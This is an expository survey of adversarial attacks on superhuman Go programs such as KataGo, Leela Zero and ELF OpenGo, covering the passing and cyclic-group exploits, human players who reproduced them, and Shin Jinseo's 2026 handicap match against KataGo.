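*A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) notes that ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reimplementation of AlphaZero, often mishandled ladders. Yet ELF OpenGo had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. According to Wang and colleagues, many programs had the same problem. It was worst early in training and with little search, but still occurred at thousands of visits per move. Ladders are common, so a shortage of examples is unlikely to be the main cause.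 The calculation is probably hard for the network to learn because it has to follow one exact path across the board.

For KataGo, Wu handled ladders with a conventional routine that reads each one to its end and passes the result to the network along with the position. The network's input consists of 18 grids of zeros and ones. Three grids mark the stones that a ladder would capture in the current position and in the positions one and two turns earlier, and a fourth marks the moves that would catch an enemy group in a ladder. Three others mark stones with one, two or three liberties. These help with a different error, in which programs occasionally failed to notice that a very large group was about to be captured.

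In a test, Wu removed all the Go-specific inputs, along with two minor rules for the end of the game. This version needed about 1.55 times as much training to reach the same strength. The test does not show how much of the increase came from removing the ladder grids.

The other well-known weakness was in an opening called Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a corner sequence named after a Chinese professional. It has many complicated variations, and in some of them a player has to find a strange-looking move to avoid falling behind. If a program overlooks that move, self-play rarely corrects the mistake, because both copies of the program share it. KataGo's developers added a large collection of flying dagger variations directly to its training. Wang and colleagues, drawing on discussions with Wu, reported in 2023 that other programs still played some of the variations badly.

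Both repairs were possible because people already understood the problems. A ladder has a simple definition, so a programmer can write a ladder reader, and players had identified the difficult variations of the flying dagger. Neither repair helps find weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

### Opponents that win by confusing

One way to look for unknown weaknesses is to train an opponent to find them. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues did this in *Adversarial Policies* (2019) with simulated robots that compete in simple sports. They call the fixed program the victim and the program trained to beat it the adversary. Because the victim no longer changes, the adversary can treat it as part of the environment and learn by trial and error, as in a single-player game. The adversary sees the victim's actions but not the numbers in the victim's network.

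The victims came from earlier research and had trained by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. They had played randomly chosen older versions of their opponents, which is closer to fictitious play than training only against the latest version. Each adversary trained for 20 million time steps, less than 3% as many as any victim.

In one of the games, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversary, playing as the blocker, never stands up. It drops to the ground in a contorted pose, and the runner often falls over without being touched. Gleave and colleagues then repeated the games with a runner that could not see the blocker's position. The table shows the share of games that the blocker won.

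| Blocker | Against the normal runner | Against the runner that cannot see it |
|---|---|---|
| Normal opponent | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | 1% |

Being able to see helps the runner against a normal opponent but greatly hurts it against the adversary, so the adversary must be winning through what the runner sees. The table also shows non-transitivity in a game where skill seems easy to rank.

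Unfamiliarity alone does not explain the result. A blocker that moved at random and one that lay limp each won less than 1% of the time, even though random movement produced activity in the victims' networks almost as unusual as the adversary's did. An out-of-distribution opponent was usually harmless in this game unless training had selected its behaviour for the effect on the victim. Similarly, a lack of similar training positions would not by itself explain a serious error in AlphaGo's fourth game.

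The attack worked less well in a sumo game. The adversary would lose at once if it fell, so it learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. It won 62% of games against one victim and 45% against another, fewer than ordinary opponents did. Retraining the runner against its adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but Gleave and colleagues then trained a new adversary that tripped the runner and won at least as often as the first.

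These experiments showed that self-play can leave serious weaknesses in a program that beats ordinary opponents, and that a short training run can find them. They could not show that a superhuman Go program had such weaknesses. The robots were well below human ability and chose each movement without search, so they could not predict a fall.

### A best response to AlphaZero

*Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022; first posted in 2020) tested a much stronger kind of victim by training opponents to beat a replica of AlphaZero at Go.

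The opponent learns roughly as AlphaZero does, but plays every game against a fixed victim program. Unlike AlphaZero's, its tree search takes the victim's moves from the victim's own policy network, so it looks for moves that work against this particular program. The victim also uses tree search in actual games, but simulating that search at every step would be very slow, so the opponent predicts only what the victim would play without search.

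In games small enough to calculate the best response exactly, the method usually obtained about 95% or more of what that response would gain. Go is too large for this check. A trained opponent there gives only a lower bound on exploitability, because a better opponent might win more.

Timbers and colleagues first attacked two versions of the victim at 800 visits per move. Their opponent won about 20% of its games against one version and 40% against the other. The version that lost more often won about 77% of its games against the other version, so choosing between them by head-to-head results would have meant picking the more exploitable one.

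The attack improved greatly when Timbers and colleagues increased the victim's search in stages during training, from 1 visit per move to 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800. They report a success rate of around 90%. Wang and colleagues, who took their figures from the paper's graph, give 90% against the victim without search and 65% against the victim at 800 visits. If each side plays each colour equally often, v* is 0, so a 65% win rate puts the exploitability at 0.3 or more. The first attempts had won fewer than half their games and so gave no useful bound, which shows that a failed attack is weak evidence that the victim is hard to exploit.

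The 65% result was the best evidence so far that self-play leaves exploitable weaknesses in very strong Go programs, even when they search. Wang and colleagues estimate that the victim at 800 visits played at least as well as a top-200 professional and may have been superhuman. They could not give a firmer estimate, partly because the replica was not public.

A high win rate might also mean that the opponent has simply become the better Go player. To rule that out, Wang and colleagues look for a third player that loses to the victim but beats the victim's attacker. The result also doesn't show whether more search would have prevented the losses, since 800 visits is a modest amount for a strong program.

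## Trained opponents that beat KataGo, 2022 and 2023

Timbers and colleagues had attacked a private replica of AlphaZero, so nobody else could measure its strength or repeat the attack. In November 2022, two groups published attacks on KataGo, which anyone can download. One group added pointless stones to recorded positions until KataGo blundered. The other, Wang and colleagues, trained an adversary that wins full games from an empty board. Many Go players refused to count this adversary's wins, but those of the group's second adversary were much harder to dismiss.

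### Adding pointless stones

Researchers have long known that changes too small for a person to notice can make a network misidentify a picture. Lan, Zhang and colleagues looked for a similar weakness in Go programs in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022). They took positions from 99 recorded games and searched for one or two extra stones that would leave the balance of the game unchanged but make a program choose a losing move.

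Every added stone is visible in Go, so they needed a definition of a harmless one. They used KataGo with 800 visits as an examiner. Write V for the examiner's estimate of the winning probability, v for the estimate of the program under attack, s for the original position and s′ for the altered one. A stone counts as meaningless if it changes V by at most 0.1, and it must lie inside territory that one side already controls. An attack on the value network succeeds if

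|v(s) − V(s)| ≤ 0.15 and |v(s′) − V(s′)| ≥ 0.5

so the program must judge the original position about right and the altered one badly wrong. In an attack on the choice of move, the program's new move must lower the winning probability by at least 0.5 in the examiner's judgement.

Each game had about 600,000 altered positions on average, far too many to examine with 800 visits each. But V(s) and V(s′) differ by at most 0.1, so any successful alteration must also satisfy |v(s′) − V(s)| ≥ 0.4. Checking this condition requires no examiner search on the altered position and ruled out more than 99% of the candidates.

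Without search, two added stones could make each of four Go programs choose a losing move in 92% to 97% of the games. When KataGo searched with 50 visits, two stones still worked in 68% of 19 games that AlphaGo Zero had played against itself, though a single stone worked in only 21%. In one position KataGo correctly played at E1, which captures a large white group. After Lan and colleagues added stones at B19 and P1, far from the fight, it played at E11 instead to save four of its own stones. Three amateur players checked 100 examples and quickly agreed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of them. They recognised all the losing moves that programs had chosen without search and 70% of those chosen with it.

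KataGo beat Leela Zero in more than 99% of games at 800 visits, but its value network was easier to fool than Leela Zero's.

Some of these failures depended on the order of the moves. The networks take the latest moves as input along with the stones, and Lan and colleagues found that the networks relied too heavily on the last move. Averaging the KataGo network's outputs for the same position under its original move order and a different one reduced the success rate of the one-stone attack from 84% to 58%.

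An opponent would also struggle to create these positions. The two-stone attack adds one stone of each colour, so the program under attack would have to waste a move as well as its opponent. Lan and colleagues acknowledged that they could not steer a program into the positions they had found. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo is not superhuman at 50 visits.

Wang and colleagues' project began with an artificial position. One of them, Michael Dennis, had constructed a board on which Black has a row of separate groups and wins by connecting them all. Whenever White plays between two groups, Black must connect them at once, and otherwise Black can connect any pair. A person can follow this rule easily, but when KataGo played both sides, it lost 40% of the games as Black. The board looked nothing like a real game, so it was unclear whether an opponent could cause a similar failure in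 a game played from the start.

### How the adversary trains

The attacker in Wang and colleagues' experiments has the same moves as any other player: it can place a stone or pass. It can also run the victim's network on any position and see the output, but it cannot see the numbers inside the network. Anyone with a copy of KataGo has at least this much access.

As in Timbers and colleagues' attack, training follows the AlphaZero loop, but every game is against the fixed victim:

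1. The adversary plays against the victim, choosing each of its moves with a tree search of 600 visits.
2. The training data include only the positions where it was the adversary's turn. The victim's turns would teach the adversary to copy the victim, when the aim is to beat it.
3. The adversary's network learns from these positions as in self-play.
4. Once the adversary wins often enough, a stronger victim replaces the current one.

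The adversary's search takes the victim's replies from the victim's policy network, as Timbers and colleagues' search did. It draws each reply at random according to the network's probabilities. On its own turns, the adversary uses the usual selection formula.

Suppose a trap wins if the victim gives the wrong reply and loses if it gives the correct one, and the victim's policy network assigns the wrong reply a probability of 95%. The adversary's search then estimates the chance of winning with the trap at about 95%. An ordinary search that found the correct reply would visit it more and more often, and the estimate would fall towards zero. The adversary's search leaves unfinished positions where the victim is to move out of its averages, presumably because the adversary's network never trains on them and would evaluate them badly.

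Predicting the victim's replies without search underestimates a victim that does search, so Wang and colleagues also built a recursive version, which runs the victim's search at each of the victim's turns in the adversary's tree. With 600 visits for the adversary and 4,096 for the victim, a single move could require around 2.5 million visits. They therefore used the recursive version mainly to find out how much the simpler version lost by leaving out the victim's search.

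The adversary's network starts with random weights. The attacker did not have the access needed to start from KataGo's network, and a fresh start also encourages the adversary to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a stronger ordinary player. But a random player loses to KataGo practically every time, so the adversary learns almost nothing from the results alone. It can still learn something from lost games because it also trains on KataGo's extra targets, such as the final owner of each point.

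A curriculum of progressively stronger victims also helps. KataGo's developers publish networks from throughout its training, and the first adversary worked through six of them, moving on whenever it won more than half its games. The second adversary's curriculum had 28 stages. It began with a tiny early network and reached KataGo's strongest rated network, still without search, at stage 11. It then faced that network with 2, 4 and so on up to 131,072 visits. From the 2-visit stage onward, it had to win 75% of its games to advance. The adversary's network stayed small, and one evaluation took about a fiftieth as much computation as one by the strongest victim.

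Wang and colleagues did not present their method as a conceptual breakthrough. They found their results striking largely because the attack was so simple.

### The passing attack

The first adversary trained for the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100, a graphics processor used in data centres. Training KataGo's network had taken at least 15,881 such days, so the attack used about 0.13% as much computation. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search.

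In these games the adversary takes a corner, leaves KataGo the rest of the board and scatters weak stones there. KataGo could easily capture most of them, but it passes while they are still on the board. The adversary then passes too, which ends the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, the scattered stones count for the adversary and the empty points around them count for neither player.

Wang and colleagues examined 250 games. After its last move before passing, KataGo predicted on average that it would win by 134.5 points, but it was about to lose by 86. If we ignore komi, these averages fit an invented position in which the adversary's corner covers 113 points and the other 248 points hold 57 KataGo stones, 30 scattered adversary stones and 161 empty points.

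| How the players count | KataGo | Adversary |
|---|---|---|
| They agree that the scattered stones are dead and remove them | 248 | 113 |
| They leave every stone on the board | 57 | 143 |

KataGo passed in 247 of the 250 games and lost all of them. It won the other three, in which it did not pass. In every game, its value network gave it more than a 99.5% chance of winning after its last move. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the outcomes almost perfectly, so these positions are not inherently too hard for a network to judge. This fits Wang and colleagues' conjecture that the games were very different from KataGo's self-play games.

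Untrained programs could sometimes exploit the weakness too. An earlier KataGo network, playing without search, lost every game to a program that made random legal moves and passed when passing would win. A program that played at random around the edge of the board won 45% of its games as White against the strongest network, usually because of komi.

A little search by KataGo stopped the attack. FAR AI, the research organisation where several of Wang's co-authors worked, puts the limit at around 8 visits per move on its page *Pass attack*. At 8 visits, the adversary won 15% of its games with its normal search and 88% with the recursive one, but at 16 visits even the recursive version won only 8%. The paper's first version, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, had reported a win rate of 54% at 64 visits and called KataGo near-superhuman at that setting. The lower figures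 come from later tests with settings closer to those of real matches.

### The objection to scoring and the patch

Go players objected that KataGo would have won these games under any rules that people use. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, one contributor counted the result as a success for KataGo because it had played as its human users would want instead of exploiting a technicality of computer scoring. Lan and colleagues also complained that the adversary lost to KataGo under realistic scoring.

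One of the paper's authors replied that the adversary and KataGo had trained under the same rules. KataGo's network receives the scoring rules as an input, and no version of area scoring that KataGo has supported would have made it the winner of the sample games, because the groups around the scattered stones were not pass-alive. KataGo does have options that make it pass earlier to suit human opponents, but Wang and colleagues had switched them off. Wu estimated that a few percent of KataGo's training data used exactly the same rules as the tests. The share rises to perhaps 10% or 20% if it includes rules that differ only in details irrelevant here, such as how they treat ko and self-capture.

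A critic answered that KataGo could have trained under these rules without learning that such a pass can lose, since positions where it does may hardly ever have come up. The critic compared KataGo to a driver on a road full of lifelike child dummies, where one figure in a thousand is a real child. A tired driver would eventually hit a child, but the critic thought this would be a poor reason to change how people learn to drive. The critic added that the network does not have to solve every problem by itself, because the program can also search.

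This was still a blind spot, because KataGo's network systematically misjudged the positions even though it received the rules as an input. But it was a shallow one, because a search only has to try a pass and the opponent's pass in reply to find the loss. The attack also did not test whether KataGo could judge which groups would live, which matters far more in real games.

Wang and colleagues then added a hard-coded rule that stops KataGo from passing while it has a legal move outside its own pass-alive territory. The adversary lost all 1,600 of its games against the patched KataGo, which confirmed that it had been winning through KataGo's early passes.

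The patch introduced a new weakness. In a seki, where whoever plays first loses stones, the right move may be to pass. In one example, the unpatched KataGo passed and won by 8.5 points, while the patched version had to play into the seki and lost by 25.5. Another adversary, which started from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up such positions consistently. It beat the patched KataGo but lost to the unpatched one.

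### The course of a cyclic game

With the early pass no longer available, the same training method produced a different attack, which changed considerably during training. Early on, the adversary exploited miscounted liberties in many kinds of position, and a Go expert on the team could find no consistent strategy. After about 220 million training steps, it was luring KataGo into building large groups with few liberties, surrounded by kos and single stones that KataGo could capture. These groups sometimes formed rings, but usually did not. From about 270 million steps, most of the attacks used a cyclic group. The adversary began to beat victims that used substantial search only near 500 million steps, when its traps no longer depended on a capture a move or two away.

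FAR AI's *Game analysis* follows a typical game in which the adversary plays White against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits per move. White opens poorly, and by move 9 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%. At move 20 White starts to build a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards the group is dead, because it has no room for two eyes and cannot escape.

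Elsewhere White plays low, mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, and Black gains influence over the rest of the centre. The team suspected that this helps White later. When White plays where Black is already strong, KataGo can, by its own estimates, ignore several moves in a row.

From move 74, White uses its small, apparently dead group to help encircle the black stones around it. Over more than 100 moves, White surrounds those stones from the outside and draws Black into connecting them into a closed ring in the upper left. The white stones inside are dead only while the ring survives. If White fills the ring's last liberty before Black captures the inner group, the whole ring comes off the board and the inner group is free.

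Until move 189, Black has many chances to save the ring and keep a huge lead with simple moves. The analysis suggests that someone who had played Go for only a few months might find them, but KataGo plays elsewhere. White's move 189 makes the capture unavoidable, and White wins by 83.5 points after another 109 moves.

KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of such a game. It often collapses only one move before the capture, long after the ring can no longer be saved. Error in a probability is usually measured as the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, which is 0.69 for an even guess and 4.6 for a program that gives itself a 99% chance of winning and loses. In the games that KataGo lost at 4,096 visits, this error stayed high until about 40 or 50 moves before the end, then fell close to its level in ordinary self-play.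 The game usually continues for a while after the capture, so the error falls too late to help KataGo.

The collapse is not always clean. In another game that FAR AI examined, with KataGo at 4,096 visits, the players were fighting a ko when the estimates began to swing:

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its own chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | under 1% |
| 254 | over 99% |
| 266 | under 1% |
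| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | under 1% |

The adversary captured the group at move 273. Its own estimates moved more slowly during these games and were less confident.

### Win rates and cost

Wang and colleagues tested their best cyclic adversary, at 600 visits per move, against KataGo with and without the passing patch.

| KataGo's visits per move | Passing patch | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
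| 1 (no search) | yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | no | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | no | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | no | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | no | 50 | 72% |

The adversary won at least as often without the patch as with it, so the patch did not cause the losses. The wins also did not depend on a disputed scoring method, because the adversary actually captured KataGo's ring of stones.

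The last two rows are less precise. The 95% confidence intervals run from about 69% to 91% at a million visits and from 58% to 84% at ten million, so the difference between the two results could be due to chance. The ten-million-visit search also ran on 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken a program slightly for a given number of visits. Still, KataGo lost most of its games at this setting, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end home hardware. Its resistance improved with more search, but far too slowly for search to be a practical defence.

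The adversary failed to win nine of the 50 games at a million visits, and in five of those nine it blundered after reaching a winning position. In all five, the recursive search found the correct move once it gave the simulated victim enough visits, which ranged from 10 to 100,000 depending on the game. Increasing the adversary's own visits beyond about 600 did not help.

The Go expert also examined ten other games, which the adversary lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits. In all ten, the adversary had set up a ring or was one stone short of completing one. In four, it could have captured the ring at once or on its next turn but let KataGo escape. In the other six, KataGo broke the encirclement, often with moves that also made sense as ordinary ways to finish a game with a large lead, so its escapes do not show that it had recognised the danger.

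The attack tends to succeed or fail by a wide margin. FAR AI's *Cyclic attack* includes sample games at 4,096 visits that the adversary won by up to 133.5 points and one that it lost by 231.5. The adversary loses heavily when the capture fails because it has already given up most of the board.

The adversary's general play is correspondingly weak. One team member, a Go novice, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points. It also played over 2,300 games against the public on the KGS server in a month and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level. Its search treated these human opponents as if they were KataGo, so it may have won fewer games than it could have. But a novice can beat the adversary, the adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats the best professionals, so the adversary cannot be winning through greater overall skill.

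Even some weaker KataGo networks resisted the attack better. As the adversary improved against strong victims, it won less often against the tiny network it had first trained against. According to the expert, this network, like a human beginner, plays many unnecessary defensive moves when ahead, and some happen to save the large group. A stronger network uses those moves to gain points elsewhere.

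The best cyclic adversary used about 2,223 V100-days, or 14% of KataGo's training compute. An earlier version trained with 7.6% already won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, and one trained with 4.7% won 65%. The adversary played about a million training games, fewer than 2% as many as KataGo. Each game in the later stages of training took a lot of compute because the victim was searching heavily.

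The cyclic attack needs enough space for a ring inside another ring. The adversary had trained on boards from 7×7 upwards, but it won with this attack only on boards of 12×12 or larger, whereas the passing attack had worked on every size. Simple scripted opponents, including those that had beaten the unpatched KataGo, had almost no success against the patched version, so forbidding the early pass made KataGo harder to beat with simple strategies.

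### Transfer to other programs

Wang and colleagues also tested the cyclic adversary, without retraining, against two other strong programs. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero with up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo with 80,000 visits per move. According to FAR AI's *Transfer*, ELF had earlier beaten top-30 professionals using a weaker network and the same amount of search.

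These win rates are low, but a player of the adversary's general strength should have won no games. On the Elo scale, a 3.5% win rate corresponds to a gap of about 580 points, so an ordinary player who won that often against ELF would be a strong professional. A novice is well over 2,000 points weaker than these programs and would win fewer than one game in 100,000. The samples are too small to show whether Leela Zero is more vulnerable than ELF, but they leave little doubt that both have a weakness the adversary can exploit.

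The test was also badly matched to the adversary's method. The adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's replies, so it relied on moves that Leela Zero and ELF often did not play. In a discussion of *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player said that the adversary had memorised particular sequences that lead KataGo into forming a ring. If another program answers an early move differently, the ring may never form, even if that program would misjudge it just as badly.

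The win rates therefore measure how well the adversary's learned sequences work against other programs, and probably understate how vulnerable those programs are. Wang and colleagues saw a practical risk that an attacker could train an adversary against an open-source program and then use it against a closed one. One of them, a Go expert, later beat Leela Zero without computer help after studying the adversary's games.

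## People who beat Go programs by hand, 2023 to 2026

The cyclic adversary chose its moves with a tree search and a copy of KataGo's network. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and the Go expert on Wang's team, learned the strategy from the adversary's game records. Pelrine then used it against several programs, with no computer help during the games, and beat KataGo. FAR AI published the results on a page called *Human games*.

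| Opponent | Visits per move | Pelrine's result |
|---|---|---|
| JBXKata005, a KataGo bot on the KGS server | set by the bot's operator | 14 wins in 15 games |
| The same bot, with nine handicap stones | set by the bot's operator | a win |
| KataGo | 100,000 | a win |
| Leela Zero | 100,000 | a win |
| Leela Zero | 4,096 | 6 wins in 9 games |

JBXKata005 ran a customised KataGo and was the strongest bot that people could play on KGS at the time. Its operator had no connection with the team. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against it, and the attack captured a ring in all 15. In the game he lost, the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. The 95% confidence interval for his win rate runs from about 68% to nearly 100%.

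The three single wins are reported without the number of attempts, so they show only that the attack can work at those settings. The handicap win is still remarkable because the bot had nine extra stones on the board before Pelrine's first move. Wang and colleagues note that a human professional with that advantage would beat any opponent practically every time.

Pelrine beat KataGo at 100,000 visits, nearly 200 times the 512 at which Wang and colleagues estimated it was already far stronger than the top professional. The network was also newer than the one the adversary had trained against. Wu had trained it for a tournament, and the team expected it to be at least as strong as the older one. In an online discussion of the attack that Wu took part in, a reader asked whether Pelrine had beaten a weakened KataGo, since the adversary had also won at ten million visits.

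Pelrine won six of nine games against Leela Zero, while the adversary won only 8 of 132. Leela Zero searched less in Pelrine's games than the 40,000 visits it could use against the adversary, and nine games is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be luck. Pelrine could adjust to Leela Zero's actual moves, while the adversary kept choosing moves to suit KataGo's replies. His games help explain the adversary's poor record, since Leela Zero apparently had much the same weakness as KataGo and the adversary was bad at reaching positions that exposed it.

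### How a person carries out the attack

A player who copies the adversary's typical game does roughly the following:

1. Start a small group in an area where the program is strong. The group doesn't need two eyes, but it must have enough liberties to survive for a long time. The program surrounds it and treats it as dead.
2. Build positions outside the surrounding stones, so that those stones can neither make two eyes nor connect to a group that is alive.
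3. Threaten to cut the surrounding stones apart, so that the program connects them into a closed ring. Wu found that KataGo's misjudgement disappeared in many positions once he edited the board to break the ring, so a chain with a gap in it is not enough.
4. Fill the ring's liberties from the outside while the program plays elsewhere.
5. Capture the ring before the program captures the small group inside, and check that the capture is large enough to win the game.

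The fourth step works only if the program ignores the moves that fill its ring's liberties. Suppose the ring has nine liberties and the group inside has five, with none shared. In a straight race the program wins easily. But each time it ignores a filling move, the ring loses a liberty and the group inside loses none. After four ignored moves each group has five, and the program can still win if it starts the race at once. If it ignores a fifth, the ring has four liberties against five and is lost even though it is the program's turn. A human opponent who counted the liberties would see this well in advance.

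A strong amateur can do all this. It is less clear how much weaker than Pelrine a player can be and still make the attack work. The adversary otherwise plays like a novice, so the attack does not require good play over the whole board, but the player must count liberties accurately, judge whether the small group will last, and keep the encirclement intact for a hundred moves or more against an opponent that punishes ordinary mistakes severely. The adversary used search to do these things. An experienced club player could probably learn the attack by studying the game records, though knowing the idea alone would probably not be enough for a beginner.

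### Wins by other people

Others soon repeated Pelrine's wins, which suggests that the wins did not depend on special access to the research. In the same discussion with Wu, Tony Wang, the attack paper's first author, pointed to a Chinese video in which KataGo and two strong Chinese programs, Golaxy and FineArt, all misjudged test positions with cyclic groups. He cautioned that this did not prove anyone could steer a game from the empty board into such a position. Wu had tried test positions on Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent copy of AlphaZero's method, and all three misjudged them as badly as KataGo did.

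When the paper appeared at a conference in 2023, Wang and colleagues reported that other people had used the attack successfully against KataGo, ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero and Sai. This removed the doubt, at least for FineArt, about whether the position could be reached in a real game. They did not list scores, so their report does not show how reliable the attack was against each program.

Different teams built these programs, so an accident of KataGo's training is an unlikely cause. But the programs had much in common, including convolutional networks, tree search and some form of self-play.

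Some participants in the discussion objected to describing any of this as people beating KataGo. One pointed out that an expensive training run had found the strategy and that the humans only carried it out. The same person imagined someone querying a perfect simulation of the chess champion Magnus Carlsen millions of times and training a program to find a line that beat it, and said it would be unclear who had won the resulting game. Another replied that any serious player would prepare for Carlsen with a computer and would happily play a refutation it found.

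The adversary found the weakness, and Wang and colleagues knew of no earlier use of it despite years of public play with KataGo. Pelrine learned a plan from the adversary but had to find the moves himself each time, because a fixed sequence would not have worked against a customised bot, a newer network and a different program.

### A novice against the adversary

The novice who beat the cyclic adversary was Tony Wang himself. He also beat the earlier passing adversary twice, by 253.5 and 314.5 points on a board with 361 points.

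*Human games* acknowledges one flaw in the test. The adversary modelled Wang as KataGo playing without search, so it planned around mistakes he was unlikely to make. The team expected it would have lost even with an accurate model of him, because it transferred badly even between versions of KataGo. Novices who played it on KGS while it was open to the public also beat it.

### Shin Jinseo's match, July 2026

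Pelrine won by leading KataGo into a kind of position it misjudged. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, tried to beat KataGo by playing ordinary Go, with a handicap in his favour.

The match was played over three games in Seoul. Shin took Black in each, with two stones on the board before KataGo's first move, and KataGo received half a point of komi. Shin had five hours per game and then 30 seconds a move, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move throughout. KataGo also had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking, according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report on the second game in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报.

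A month after Shin's match against KataGo, Lantz (2026) interviewed the American Go teacher Nate Morse in *go lives*. Morse valued the two-stone handicap at about 18.5 points. Two stones give Black one full extra move plus the half-move that komi normally offsets. By the same reckoning, the nine stones that Pelrine gave away are worth roughly 105 points, if each additional stone is worth the same. Pelrine could therefore win after giving away several times the head start that Shin needed to compete with KataGo.

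Shin lost the first game on 17 July, resigning after 245 moves (이, 2026, *이세돌 이후 10년… 신진서도 넘지 못한 AI의 벽*). KataGo had played a strange approach move in its first turns, and according to Morse, Shin said it had upset his judgement. Shin expected moves designed to exploit him and played too defensively, then overcompensated by starting a fight in the centre.

Shin won the second game on 19 July by 4.5 points. It began with Mi Yuting's flying dagger, the long corner opening described earlier, which filled much of one corner with moves he had already studied. He nearly lost his lead in a fight in the middle of the game, and said afterwards that at one point he thought he was losing. 천 (2026), in *'인류 대표' 신진서, 2점으로 AI 뛰어넘었다…혈투 끝에 4집반승*, described him as the first professional to beat KataGo in an official game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine*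 calls him the first human to defeat KataGo, but Pelrine had done that about three years earlier.

Shin won the deciding game on 21 July by 11.5 points. 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026), citing the Korean news agency Yonhap, describes a quiet game in which both sides mostly took territory. At move 80 Shin attacked and built a large area from the top into the centre, which he turned into points. He had started about 18.5 points ahead and lost only seven points of that lead.

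### Whether a blind spot decided the match

Lantz asked Morse whether the cyclic attack had played any part, and Morse answered that it was "not at all part" of how Shin won. The course of the games supports this. When the cyclic attack works, KataGo's estimated winning chance stays near 100% until shortly before it loses a huge group, and the final margin is often 80 points or more. In the third game, Shin had an estimated 99% chance of winning from the first move, and he won by less than his starting advantage. KataGo failed to catch up, which did not require it to misjudge anything.

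Programs used to misplay some variations of the flying dagger, but KataGo's developers had added many of them to its training, and the reports do not mention a blunder in the opening. Shin chose the flying dagger because a long, familiar sequence uses up part of the board. He could play dozens of moves from memory while keeping his lead, and the remaining area gave KataGo fewer chances to catch up. Morse thought that KataGo was at a disadvantage here because nothing in its search represents an opponent who has memorised the answers. Shin could easily play a sequence that would be difficult to work out at the board. KataGo can have this limitation even when its network judges the position correctly.

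Smaller errors may still have helped Shin. People who ran KataGo at home with much more search found different moves for the fight in the second game. Morse hesitated to call the match moves mistakes, and thought they may have slightly reduced KataGo's chances in a game it was already losing. More search fixed them, as one would expect with ordinary errors, whereas even ten million visits often failed to fix the cyclic blind spot. Shin also knows the program's habits well. In commentaries on his own championship games, he has pointed out KataGo recommendations that he considers wrong, but none of the accounts of the match describes him steering towards a position that KataGo misjudges.

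KataGo's settings are a more likely part of the explanation. KataGo has a special mode for handicap games, which Morse said came from training games between a copy with many visits and a copy with few. The copy with more visits learns to play complicated, risky moves that a weaker opponent will probably answer badly. Without this mode, KataGo tends to choose moves that would be good against itself, which is a poor way to recover 18 points from a human.

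Morse believed that KataGo's handicap mode was off or turned down, because it played less aggressively than it should have. But he had earlier taken its strange opening move in the first game as a sign that the mode was on, saying the move would be extremely rare without it. Morse said the sponsors hope to hold a match every year, and that next time they may let KataGo use handicap mode and compute during its opponent's turns, while still giving two stones.

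The time limit probably mattered less, because a modern graphics card can run far more than 512 visits in 20 seconds. KataGo was still searching well beyond the level at which it had overtaken the best humans in 2022.

Even so, the result surprised people. FineArt regularly gives professionals two stones in casual online games and, by Morse's estimate, wins about 90% of them, or slightly less against the very best. If Shin had only a 10% chance in each game, he would win at least two out of three about 3% of the time. With a 30% chance per game, this rises to 22%. Professionals in the casual games have a minute per move, while Shin had five hours and a large prize to play for, so his chances were probably well above theirs, though three games are too few to show by how much.

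### Whether KataGo is superhuman

The two kinds of human win have revived an argument over whether the word "superhuman" fits KataGo at all.

Shin, the best player in the world, needed a two-stone handicap to make his games against KataGo competitive. Morse thinks Shin is the strongest human player in history but has no doubt that KataGo is superhuman. He estimates that a perfect player who did not know KataGo's particular weaknesses would gain less than 14 points on it over a whole game, and perhaps no more than the usual komi of 7.5 points. Morse considered whether Shin's seven-point loss in the third game put him as close to KataGo as KataGo is to perfect play, but did not believe it did. Shin was deliberately giving up small amounts to keep the game simple, which a player can do only when ahead.

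On this view, the ring attack changes little, because every player makes mistakes and someone who hunts for them will find them. Morse expects KataGo to have many other exploitable patterns, most of them harder for people to understand than the ring. He finds them uninteresting because he thinks further training can remove each one once somebody has found it. Attempts to remove such patterns through training have had mixed results.

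The argument against calling these programs superhuman is that people would not expect a person to beat a superhuman program 14 times out of 15, let alone after giving it nine stones. Elo ratings do not support the claim, because their prediction for Pelrine against KataGo was far off. A human professional who lost a ring like this would also be on guard in the next game, but JBXKata005 lost one in all 15 games because a fixed network does not learn from its defeats.

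Morse also thought that Shin was better than KataGo at reading (calculating sequences of moves) in all three games, while KataGo was better at judging which of the resulting positions was best. This is one teacher's impression from three games, but if it is right, KataGo's advantage over people comes mostly from the same network evaluations that fail when a ring is on the board.

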